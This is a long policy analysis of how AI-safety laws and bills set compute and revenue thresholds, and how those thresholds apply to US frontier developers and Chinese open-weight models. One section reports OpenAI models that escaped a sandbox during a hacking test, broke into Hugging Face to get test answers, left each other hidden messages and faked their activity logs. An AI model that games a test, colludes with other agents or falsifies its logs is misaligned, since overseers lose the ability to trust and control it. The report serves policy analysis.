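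The low revenue threshold is the most useful change for a laboratory such as Safe Superintelligence, which has investors but no product. The bill does not define "gross revenues" either. If interest counts, a laboratory with about $420 million in the bank at 4 percent would earn more than $50 million in three years, whereas California's test would require a balance of $12.5 billion at that rate. If interest does not count, the laboratory stays in the lower tier however much it spends. If the bill required either condition instead of both, a laboratory that met only the non-revenue condition would still leave the lower tier. Anthropic's proposal requires only one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

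The bill also removes most of the delay for companies that grow quickly, because it recalculates the totals on the first day of each month. The developer in the earlier example earned $20 million in January, and its revenue grew by 20 percent a month. Its total revenue would pass $50 million in March, and it would become a large frontier developer on April 1 if it had spent $1 billion. Under California's law, it would not become one until the following January. Once the bill's first year had passed, the developer would have 90 days to publish a safety framework.

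The spending test also has a gap. At the earlier estimate of $125 million for a run of 10^26 operations, a developer could complete seven such runs in three years for $875 million and stay in the lower tier if it spent little on anything else. As computing gets cheaper, more runs will fit under the limit.

The definition of an affiliate also looks like a drafting mistake. Two entities are affiliates if, "through an intermediary", one controls the other or both are under common control. Read literally, this excludes a parent company that owns a developer directly but includes one that owns it through a holding company. California's definition covers both direct and indirect control. A court might well correct the error, but Congress could fix it by adding the words "directly or".

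### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who could raise, but not lower, the compute and financial thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to set levels that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude others, taking into account better algorithms and cheaper hardware. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review whether an increase is warranted and publish the conclusion.

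Allowing only increases is sensible for the financial thresholds, which inflation makes easier to reach each year. For compute, it conflicts with the criteria. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in July 2026 will take about 1.1 × 10^25 by July 2028, around the time of a first review. An official who followed the criteria would want to lower the threshold by a factor of nine, but that would take a new act of Congress because the bill would let the official only keep or raise it.

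An earlier federal bill would at least have allowed its definition of covered systems to be broadened or narrowed. It gave the Secretary of Energy authority over systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and let the secretary propose a new definition. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Congress would have had to approve any change by joint resolution. That would have made changes slow, though Congress can act more easily on an official's specific proposal than on a general worry about efficient models.

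### Capability after coverage

The FRONTIER Act first uses compute and financial criteria to determine which developers it covers, then requires those developers to assess their models' capabilities. In its framework, a large frontier developer must identify the thresholds it uses to judge whether each frontier model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also explain how it assesses its models against those thresholds and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The developer must use a third party to assess the risk that a model will exceed the thresholds.

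The developer would still write the thresholds, though the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Every large developer would also need a yearly audit of whether it follows its framework. Only very large developers would face a broader assessment, by a licensed "independent verification organisation", of whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. A large developer with a weak cyber threshold could therefore pass its audit by applying that threshold faithfully. The minimum requirements would have to be specific to prevent this.

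The bill improves on California's definition of a critical safety incident by dropping the requirement that harm result. Any theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control over such a model would count. This would give the government far more warnings about covered models, but none about models below the compute threshold.

The same threshold limits the government's emergency power. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* summarises that power as letting the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit models that pose an "imminent catastrophic risk". This capability trigger depends on what a model might do, but it covers only frontier models because the bill, like California's act, defines catastrophic risk in terms of them. The power would therefore not reach a model below 10^26 operations, even if it was about to help somebody attack a power grid. Removing the compute threshold from this one definition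 would let the power reach any foundation model without adding any routine reports.

### Trahan's revision and the bill's prospects

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on containing AI systems. In mid-September, Obernolte still hoped for a November hearing.

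Trahan then revised the bill without him. On November 19, her office announced a summary of the new version and promised the full text later, in a release carried by the Targeted News Service. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the main change is that the revision would allow stricter state laws, whereas the July bill would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

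The revision affects coverage as well as duties. Under the July bill, a state that extended these duties to developers below 10^26 operations could have faced a court challenge, but under the revision it could argue that a lower threshold is more protective.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. If this duty applied to companies outside the existing tiers, it would be a new kind of trigger, based on how a company does its research. The reported changes do not include a lower compute threshold. Hashim and colleagues wrote on December 4 that Obernolte had still not formally joined the new bill, though Trahan said they were talking.

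### Compulsory testing

Other members of Congress want the government to test models whether or not developers volunteer. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers of covered foundation models would have to give the NSA access before first releasing a model and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a broader list than in Trump's order. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment.

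The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the NSA would need enough capacity to finish on time. If the bill covered the roughly 17 models forecast to pass 10^26 operations in 2026, spread evenly over the year, the NSA would have one or two reviews in progress at any time, or about three if it always used the extension. With a threshold of 10^25, it would have about five in progress with extensions. This workload looks manageable for a large agency, but reviews of modified models would add to it, and it would grow quickly if every significant update counted as a substantial modification.

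Compulsory access ends the NSA's dependence on volunteers but does not fully remove the circularity, because somebody must still define a covered model before the review shows what the model can do. The bill directs the Commerce Department to write regulations for covered models. If those regulations used a modest compute threshold to decide who must submit to a review, and based the consequences on the review's findings, they would closely resemble the testing-only threshold described earlier.

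Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require a licence before a developer can release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release, which would close the gap for a laboratory that releases nothing. Its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft soon after. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the strongest of the three main frontier bills. The bill's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months.

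Evaluators who work inside a company can see new abilities as they appear and check how much effort went into a test, which makes them a good solution to the problem of self-assessment. But the government can place them only in companies it has already identified, so they would reveal little about an obscure developer below the thresholds.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of Congress introduced in July, deals with what happens after someone recognises a danger. In *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*, Benedetto and Lewis (2026) describe it as requiring certain developers to keep the ability to shut down covered systems. Developers have to build that ability in advance, so a test that comes too late would be a poor trigger for the requirement. A developer could shut down models running on its own machines, but not copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

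Companion bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would attach the most severe consequences to a plain compute trigger. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bills would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is running, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. Because even a careful estimate of training compute can be off by 30 percent, a crude threshold is harder to justify in a criminal law than in Europe's rebuttable presumption, which uses the same number.

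None of these bills is likely to become law quickly. A bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted in favor, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

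Wiblin sees signs that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches could attract majorities of that size. The first two are also the remedies that depend least on measuring capability in advance, provided Congress does not restrict them to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

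## 2026: foreign and open-weight models

Most of the laws and bills so far are written for developers that the government can find, question and fine. But many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. People often call these models "uncovered", which can mean that the law does not extend to a foreign company, that the model falls below the trigger, or that no regulator could make the company comply. Each problem needs its own remedy. Lowering a compute trigger does not help if the company ignores regulators, and requiring a local representative does not help if the model still falls below the trigger.

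### Where each law applies

A foreign company is a provider under the EU AI Act even if it offers its model in Europe free of charge. Under the Commission's guidelines, uploading the model to a public repository counts as offering it. Before offering a model in the Union, a provider from outside it must appoint an authorised representative there, who checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy and answers the AI Office's questions. A representative who believes the provider is breaking the law must resign and tell the Office why.

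Providers of free and open-source models need not appoint a representative in Europe unless the model poses systemic risk. The 10^25 threshold can therefore determine whether a Chinese open-weight developer must assess catastrophic risks and appoint a representative.

New York's RAISE Act puts its territorial limit in its definition of the models it covers. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, the law covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operated in whole or in part" in the state. A Beijing developer's model could meet that condition even if the developer had no office in New York. The condition doesn't seem to require the developer itself to operate the model. Read literally, the law could apply to a model because an American firm runs a downloaded copy in Albany, while the duties would fall on the company that trained it.

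A large frontier developer registers in New York by filing a statement that gives its main place of business, its major owners and three contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and the state would struggle to collect even that from a company with no American assets. But New York publishes a list of the developers that have filed. A bank choosing a model could consult the list, so a foreign developer that isn't on it might lose more in sales than it would owe in fines.

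California's law does not mention territory. Gluck notes that it is not expressly limited to developers based in California, and that Governor Newsom presented it as a blueprint beyond the state's borders. A foreign company would object that California courts presume a statute does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. The duty to publish a report on releasing a model would probably survive that objection if the developer offers the model to Californians. The duty to summarise the risks of using a model internally is more open to challenge when that use takes place in Beijing.

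South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, expressly covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. The figure commonly given for its safety duties is 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute. A foreign company without a Korean office must name a local representative if it reportedly meets any one of these tests:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year;
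- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) in that year;
- an average of at least 1 million Korean users a day in the last three months of that year.

These tests determine which developers must name a representative in South Korea. Unlike California's revenue test, they don't narrow the group that meets the compute threshold. The user test can reach a popular free chatbot with hardly any revenue. But if Koreans download a model and run it themselves, its developer gains no revenue or countable users. Enforcement is also light, with a reported maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to name a representative and a grace period of at least a year.

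### How much compute the Chinese models took

DeepSeek released V4-Pro, its largest open-weight model, in the spring of 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The parameter formula gives

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

This is 3 percent below the European threshold and about a tenth of the American one. The table compares it with two later models, whose token counts are assumptions.

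| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | 104.2 billion | 15.5 to 36 trillion (assumed) | 9.7 × 10^24 to 2.3 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8 or 16 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 1.6 to 3.2 × 10^24 |

V4-Pro's pre-training total excludes the compute used in later training. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. Each specialist learned from worked examples and then went through reinforcement learning with the same group comparison as R1. DeepSeek then trained a single model on answers it wrote itself, teaching it to match the probabilities the specialists gave to each next token. If this later training took 5 percent as much compute as pre-training, as it did for R1, V4-Pro's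 total would be 1.02 × 10^25 floating-point operations, just above the European threshold.

Lawyers could dispute whether the specialists' training counts. The Commission excludes the training of a "parent" model in distillation. The specialists seem to fit that description, although DeepSeek made them from the same base model and in order to build the final one. California counts later modifications to a model but doesn't say whether these include modified copies whose skills are distilled into the final model. In any case, the Commission allows a 30 percent margin of error, so DeepSeek could honestly report a total above or below 10^25.

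The Chinese company Moonshot AI gives the size of its Kimi K3 model as 2.8 trillion parameters in *Kimi K3* (2026). A set of study notes on the company's technical report, also titled *Kimi K3* and written by Diogenes / Oratis, puts the active parameters at 104.2 billion and describes a similar final stage with nine specialists. The low end of the range in the table uses the 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot reported for an earlier model in *Kimi K2* (2025). The high end uses 36 trillion, the size of the data sets in the Commission's examples. K3 is probably above the European threshold. It is almost certainly below the American threshold of 10^26, which Moonshot would have needed 160 trillion tokens to reach.

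The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Its earlier model GLM-4.7, from December 2025, is a rough guide to how much compute GLM-5.2 took to train. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4.7 took 4.4 × 10^24 operations, so Z.ai would have had to increase its training compute 23-fold in six months to pass the American threshold.

DeepSeek's next model may have needed far less compute than V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a base model with 8 or 16 billion active parameters performs about as well as V4-Pro's on DeepSeek's own tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, which do not measure dangerous abilities. Even with 16 billion active parameters, the model would have needed 104 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the result holds up, the threshold might cover V4-Pro but miss a successor that is about as capable.

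The $500 million revenue test applies only to developers above 10^26 operations, so it doesn't matter for any of these models. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, but its Qwen3-Max used 1.5 × 10^25 operations, according to a speculative estimate by Epoch AI. As of May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch tracked only three models above 10^26, all of them American: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

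Michigan's H.B. 4668 would base coverage on spending instead. CSIS describes it as covering developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for a model and more than $100 million on compute for all their models in the previous 12 months. At the earlier price of $1.25 per 10^18 operations, V4-Pro's pre-training would have cost about $12 million, which meets the first condition. DeepSeek would have to spend about eight times that amount in a year to meet the second. CSIS suggests that the yearly total might include the hundreds of experiments behind a cheap final run, which would make a company like DeepSeek more likely to be covered.

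### Checking a reported figure

These estimates depend largely on what the companies choose to publish. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, so a developer could not hide a false figure for long. Training tokens are much harder to check. If DeepSeek had trained V4-Pro on 45 trillion tokens and reported 33 trillion, its true training compute would be 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and an outsider could not easily find out.

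A regulator could look for evidence from the machines instead. Ansari assesses several ways of doing so:

| Check | What it offers | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip types, chip-hours and network use | Cover one provider at a time and miss a company's own machines | Available now |
| Software that recognises AI training | 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs | Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work | Available with cooperative providers |
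| Customer identity checks | The name and owners of whoever rents the chips | A customer can split a run among several providers | Near term |
| Power monitoring | Signs of a large cluster | Cannot tell training from, say, climate simulation | Available for rough detection |
| Meters built into chips | A direct count of operations | No working prototype | Needs research |

Power monitoring would work better for larger runs. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours on H100s at 40 percent utilisation. At 700 watts per chip, it would use about 4.9 gigawatt-hours, an average of 3.4 megawatts over two months. A run of 10^26 operations would average 34 megawatts over the same period. Since a large data center can draw hundreds of megawatts, a run near the European threshold could easily go unnoticed among its other work.

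Chip meters would give the most direct evidence, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be in enough chips. The meters would also have to resist tampering. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and anyone with access to the chip's firmware can reach them.

An American or European regulator can use few of these checks on a model trained in China, because the billing records and electricity meters are there, and a government that wanted to protect a national company could withhold or falsify the data. Ansari recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with. That standard makes sense under a treaty that gives inspectors access, but a California or EU disclosure law doesn't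 give them access in China.

### How far behind the open models are

Chinese models that fall below the American threshold can be about as capable as American models trained with far more compute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 148.2 points and xAI's Grok 4 147.4, with margins of error that overlap almost completely. Epoch estimates that training K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Its estimate for Grok 4, which is speculative, is about 5 × 10^26, or 86 times as many. Grok 4 came out about six months earlier, and later models usually need less compute to reach the same capability, but this gap is unusually large.

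Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The difference is about 8 points, similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap has widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

This estimate depends on how researchers test the models. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If Epoch's index understated the gap by that much, the true gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. The paper also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because they often run open models through outside hosts whose versions may perform worse. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, points out that standard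 tests also give models very simple tools, whereas developers train them to work with more elaborate coding software.

The closest evidence on a catastrophic risk comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

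AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The second kind simulates whole networks. The main example is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to break through, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then, so V4-Pro's gap on that test was longer than the headline range.

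AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, including biology, from these results. It also doesn't know whether open models will soon match the large jump in hacking ability it saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Kimi K3 had not caught up with the April jump when AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best models did so on about 20. But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which CAISI takes as evidence that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks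 on its own once someone gives it initial access.

The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result overstates what K3 could do against a well-protected company. Still, it is hard to call a model with this ability harmless just because it took less than a quarter of 10^26 operations to train.

### After the download

Once a company publishes a model's weights, other companies can offer the model too. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes an analyst who expected large hosting platforms such as Databricks to offer K3. California and New York place the duties on whoever trained the model, so a company that only hosts it has none. But the host can monitor customers, block dangerous requests and close accounts, and a state can fine it if it is American. A law could require hosts to tell a regulator when they start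 offering a powerful foreign model and to report serious incidents involving it. The host could not explain how the developer trained the model, but officials would at least have a company to question.

Such a rule would not reach people who run the model on their own machines, where they can remove its safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. GLM-5.2 also seemed better than other Chinese open models at resisting prompts meant to get around its safeguards. That resistance is useful when a company hosts the model but gives little protection once a user controls the weights.

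Under the European guidelines, a company that modifies a downloaded model can become the provider of the modified model. Cursor, an American company that sells a programming tool, built a model on Kimi K2.5. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as writing that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base. If Epoch's estimate for K2.5 is right, Cursor added about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 2.3 × 10^25. The added compute is far above the one-third limit, so Cursor would be the provider of a model that the law presumes to pose systemic risk, although K2.5 itself was below the threshold. The same model would have less than a quarter of the compute needed for coverage in California.

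California's rule becomes hard to apply once an open-weight model passes 10^26 operations. Suppose Moonshot releases such a model and an American start-up fine-tunes it for $5,000. The compute total for the start-up's version includes the original training run, so that version is also a frontier model. It is unclear whether the start-up has "trained" it under the act. If it has, it must publish a transparency report and report critical incidents for a model whose original training it knows little about. If it hasn't, the state must rely on Moonshot for those disclosures.

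Europe has a similar problem when a foreign developer's licence clearly excludes the European market. The Commission's guidelines then treat a company that builds the model into a product for Europe as the model's provider. This gives the AI Office somebody to hold responsible, but a small software company may be unable to get the training records it needs to comply.

### Whether domestic reports are enough

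The United States, at least, might learn most of what it needs by covering only its own companies. The leading closed models are American, so a report on what they can do in spring also helps predict what anyone may be able to download by autumn. AISI treats this lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. American companies are also easier to question and fine than Chinese ones.

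Governments can also test open-weight models without waiting for a report. Moonshot put K3 on its own service on July 16 and promised the weights by July 27. CAISI and AISI published their first results on July 23 without needing California or New York to require anything of Moonshot, although the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

The main objection is that domestic reports help predict foreign models only in areas where American companies lead. The American lead has been measured in general ability and hacking, but a Chinese laboratory could be ahead with a specialised biological model. An American company's report also cannot describe the safeguards on a Chinese model, a theft of its weights, or a loss of control inside the company that built it. Outside testers can examine a model only after its developer gives somebody access, so they miss the period when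 the developer is using it internally.

Reporting delays also shorten the time to prepare. If a company assesses a model just before release and California learns of it three months later from a quarterly summary of internal risks, a gap of four to seven months leaves one to four months to prepare. Earlier assessments would leave more time. But the state receives these summaries only for models above 10^26 operations, so if an American company reaches the frontier with less compute, officials may get no warning from its reports either.

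## Late 2026: incidents and frontier models below 10^26

By the end of its first year in force, California's SB 53 had not produced a required report on the best-known AI incident so far. Anthropic had also revealed that most of its new models used too little compute to count as frontier models under the law. Anthropic and the company involved in the incident are both based in San Francisco, so neither gap involved a foreign developer.

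### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own.

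OpenAI then disclosed its part without being required to. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, said at a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He seems to have meant the law's definition of a critical safety incident, not its compute threshold. The table compares the attack with the four kinds of incident in that definition.

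| Kind of incident | The July attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to the model's weights, and death or injury results | No reported theft of weights or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No reported harm near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of the model, and death or injury results | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt |
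| The model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce such behavior, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that deception of the developer is a separate ground for a report and requires no injury. The exclusion for tests applies only to this ground, and only when the developer designed the test to produce the deception. KQED describes the duty slightly too narrowly, as limited to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

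OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks like an attempt to deceive whoever monitors it, and a hacking test isn't obviously designed to produce that. OpenAI could reply that anyone who tells a model to hack should expect it to evade monitoring too. It could also deny that the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define how large an increase is material, which leaves companies a lot of room to decide they have nothing to report. Snow gave his view about two weeks before METR published its findings, so the public record doesn't show whether the state considered the faked logs.

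The compute threshold could also rule out a report. All four kinds of incident must involve a frontier model, which is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI rarely publishes training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether either model meets that definition. If neither does, OpenAI would have had no incident to report under SB 53 even if its agents had injured someone. The public explanations for the missing report all concern the type of incident, so there is no good evidence that the compute threshold was the reason.

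Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed the earlier bill would have covered the attack. That is uncertain for the same reason, because SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, along with a cost threshold of $100 million. If the models were below the compute threshold, neither law would have covered them. Wiener's point about audits is better supported, since SB 1047 required them for covered models and SB 53 does not.

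OpenAI had no legal duty to report the attack, so it largely controlled what the public learned about it. According to Mission Local, the outside investigators could examine only the 18 days from June 26 through July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had responded. A report under SB 53 would not have told the public much either, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. But it would have given officials a basis for asking about the irregular activity in May.

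SB 53 may have given the state some information in another way. Large frontier developers must regularly send Cal OES summaries of the risks from using their frontier models internally, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But a company could argue that testing a model is not the same as using it, and if the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the company doesn't have to summarize its risks at all.

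Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". New York had a similar problem earlier, when outsiders couldn't tell whether silent companies were exempt or breaking the law. A company that sends California no incident reports may have had no incidents or only incidents outside the definition, may be using models below the compute threshold, or may be ignoring the law.

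### OpenAI's proposed amendment and the state's lawsuit

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack and similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed would fit that description, but none of them had triggered a report under the existing law.

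The amendment would keep the compute threshold and would interact badly with the wording of the definitions. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run meant to exceed 10^26 operations, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than that. Suppose a company plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and tests a copy of the model at 6 × 10^25. Read literally, the definitions already cover the company, but the copy is not yet a frontier model. An amendment aimed at models in training would have to use the planned total, or it would miss roughly the first half of this run.

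In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta instead sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor its tests, and he called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. Neither of these legal claims depends on training compute or revenue, so in principle Bonta could bring them against a developer of any size. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and he knew about this incident because the two companies had made it public.

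### California's November report

Governor Newsom had asked four experts to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. The Government Operations Agency consulted them and set out the results in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state released on November 18. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists proposals for independent testing throughout training and deployment, broader incident reporting, state power to order an emergency shutdown, and authority to cap recursive self-improvement.

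The announcement promises "baseline standards for all AI developers". Taken literally, this would remove the compute and revenue thresholds. The standards would cover DeepSeek-R1, but also a student project that used a millionth as much compute, and paying for independent tests of every such project would be absurd. Other parts of the plan are narrower. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the duty to demonstrate a working shutdown as applying to developers of large AI systems. Legislators would still have to decide what counts as large, so promising standards for everyone doesn't settle the choice of trigger.

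The proposals on incidents would widen the duty to report and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. For the Hugging Face attack, only the wider duty matters, because a shorter deadline has no effect on an incident that nobody has to report. The new definition might also drop the injury requirement but still cover only frontier models. In that case, a company whose agent breaks into a hospital's network would not have to report it if the agent was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold.

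Two of the recommendations depend less on the compute threshold. One would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. SB 53's whistleblower chapter already covers dangers from foundation models of any size, so this change could lead to warnings about models that no other disclosure rule covers. Outside contractors may also risk less than staff by reporting a bad test result, though they may lose future work.

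The other would require developers to disclose the computing power they use to automate AI development. This measures a company's activity instead of the training of one model. A company might train its best model with 5 × 10^25 operations and then use 10^27 operations in a year to run copies of it as researchers. California's current definitions count only the first number. If the danger is that AI systems will design their successors with little human involvement, the second number is much more relevant. It is also difficult to count, because engineers may use the same agent for research and for ordinary office work.

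California could act on the report quickly. Legislators were due back in Sacramento on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with them on full incident reporting and shutdown authority. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, November 2026) suggested that the states might be the best chance for fast action and that California could pass such legislation early in 2027.

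### Anthropic's statement about its own models

In early December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. A Chinese wire report, 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), attributes the statement to the company and adds that Anthropic had talked with OpenAI about the pace of frontier development.

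The statement doesn't include model names, so outsiders can't match it to the risks of particular models. Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but the statement doesn't show whether Mythos 5 is below the threshold. It also omits the models' training compute totals. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and one trained with 10^25 are both below 10^26, but only the first would be covered if California halved its threshold.

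It also does not explain how Anthropic counted operations. Suppose pre-training took 7 × 10^25 operations, and reinforcement learning took another 4 × 10^25 to generate attempts and 10^25 to train on them, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. A company that left out the attempts would get 8 × 10^25 and could truthfully say, by its own method, that the model was below the threshold. If Anthropic trained some of these models on the outputs of a larger one, the larger model's training would probably not count under California's definition. No outside party has confirmed the figures, and outsiders have little to check them against when a model is closed.

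Anthropic also stands to benefit from the statement. It has been campaigning since June for a lower compute threshold, which the statement strongly supports. Its shares had just started trading at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim and colleagues, and investors like to hear that a company can build leading models with less computing power. But Anthropic is also in effect admitting that the law doesn't cover some of its most capable products, which a company trying to avoid regulation would have little reason to volunteer.

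The claim also fits Epoch AI's findings about GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, which make it unsurprising that a frontier model could use several times 10^25 operations in training. The claim is reasonable evidence that frontier models can fall below the threshold, but it is too vague to show by how much.

If McCandlish is right, SB 53's requirements for safety frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports do not apply to most of Anthropic's new models. Anthropic still publishes long system cards for its models, but it could stop doing so for those below the threshold without violating SB 53.

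SB 53's ban on misleading statements might not cover a false claim about a smaller model's danger either, because the law's main chapter defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models. The state's general consumer laws could still apply.

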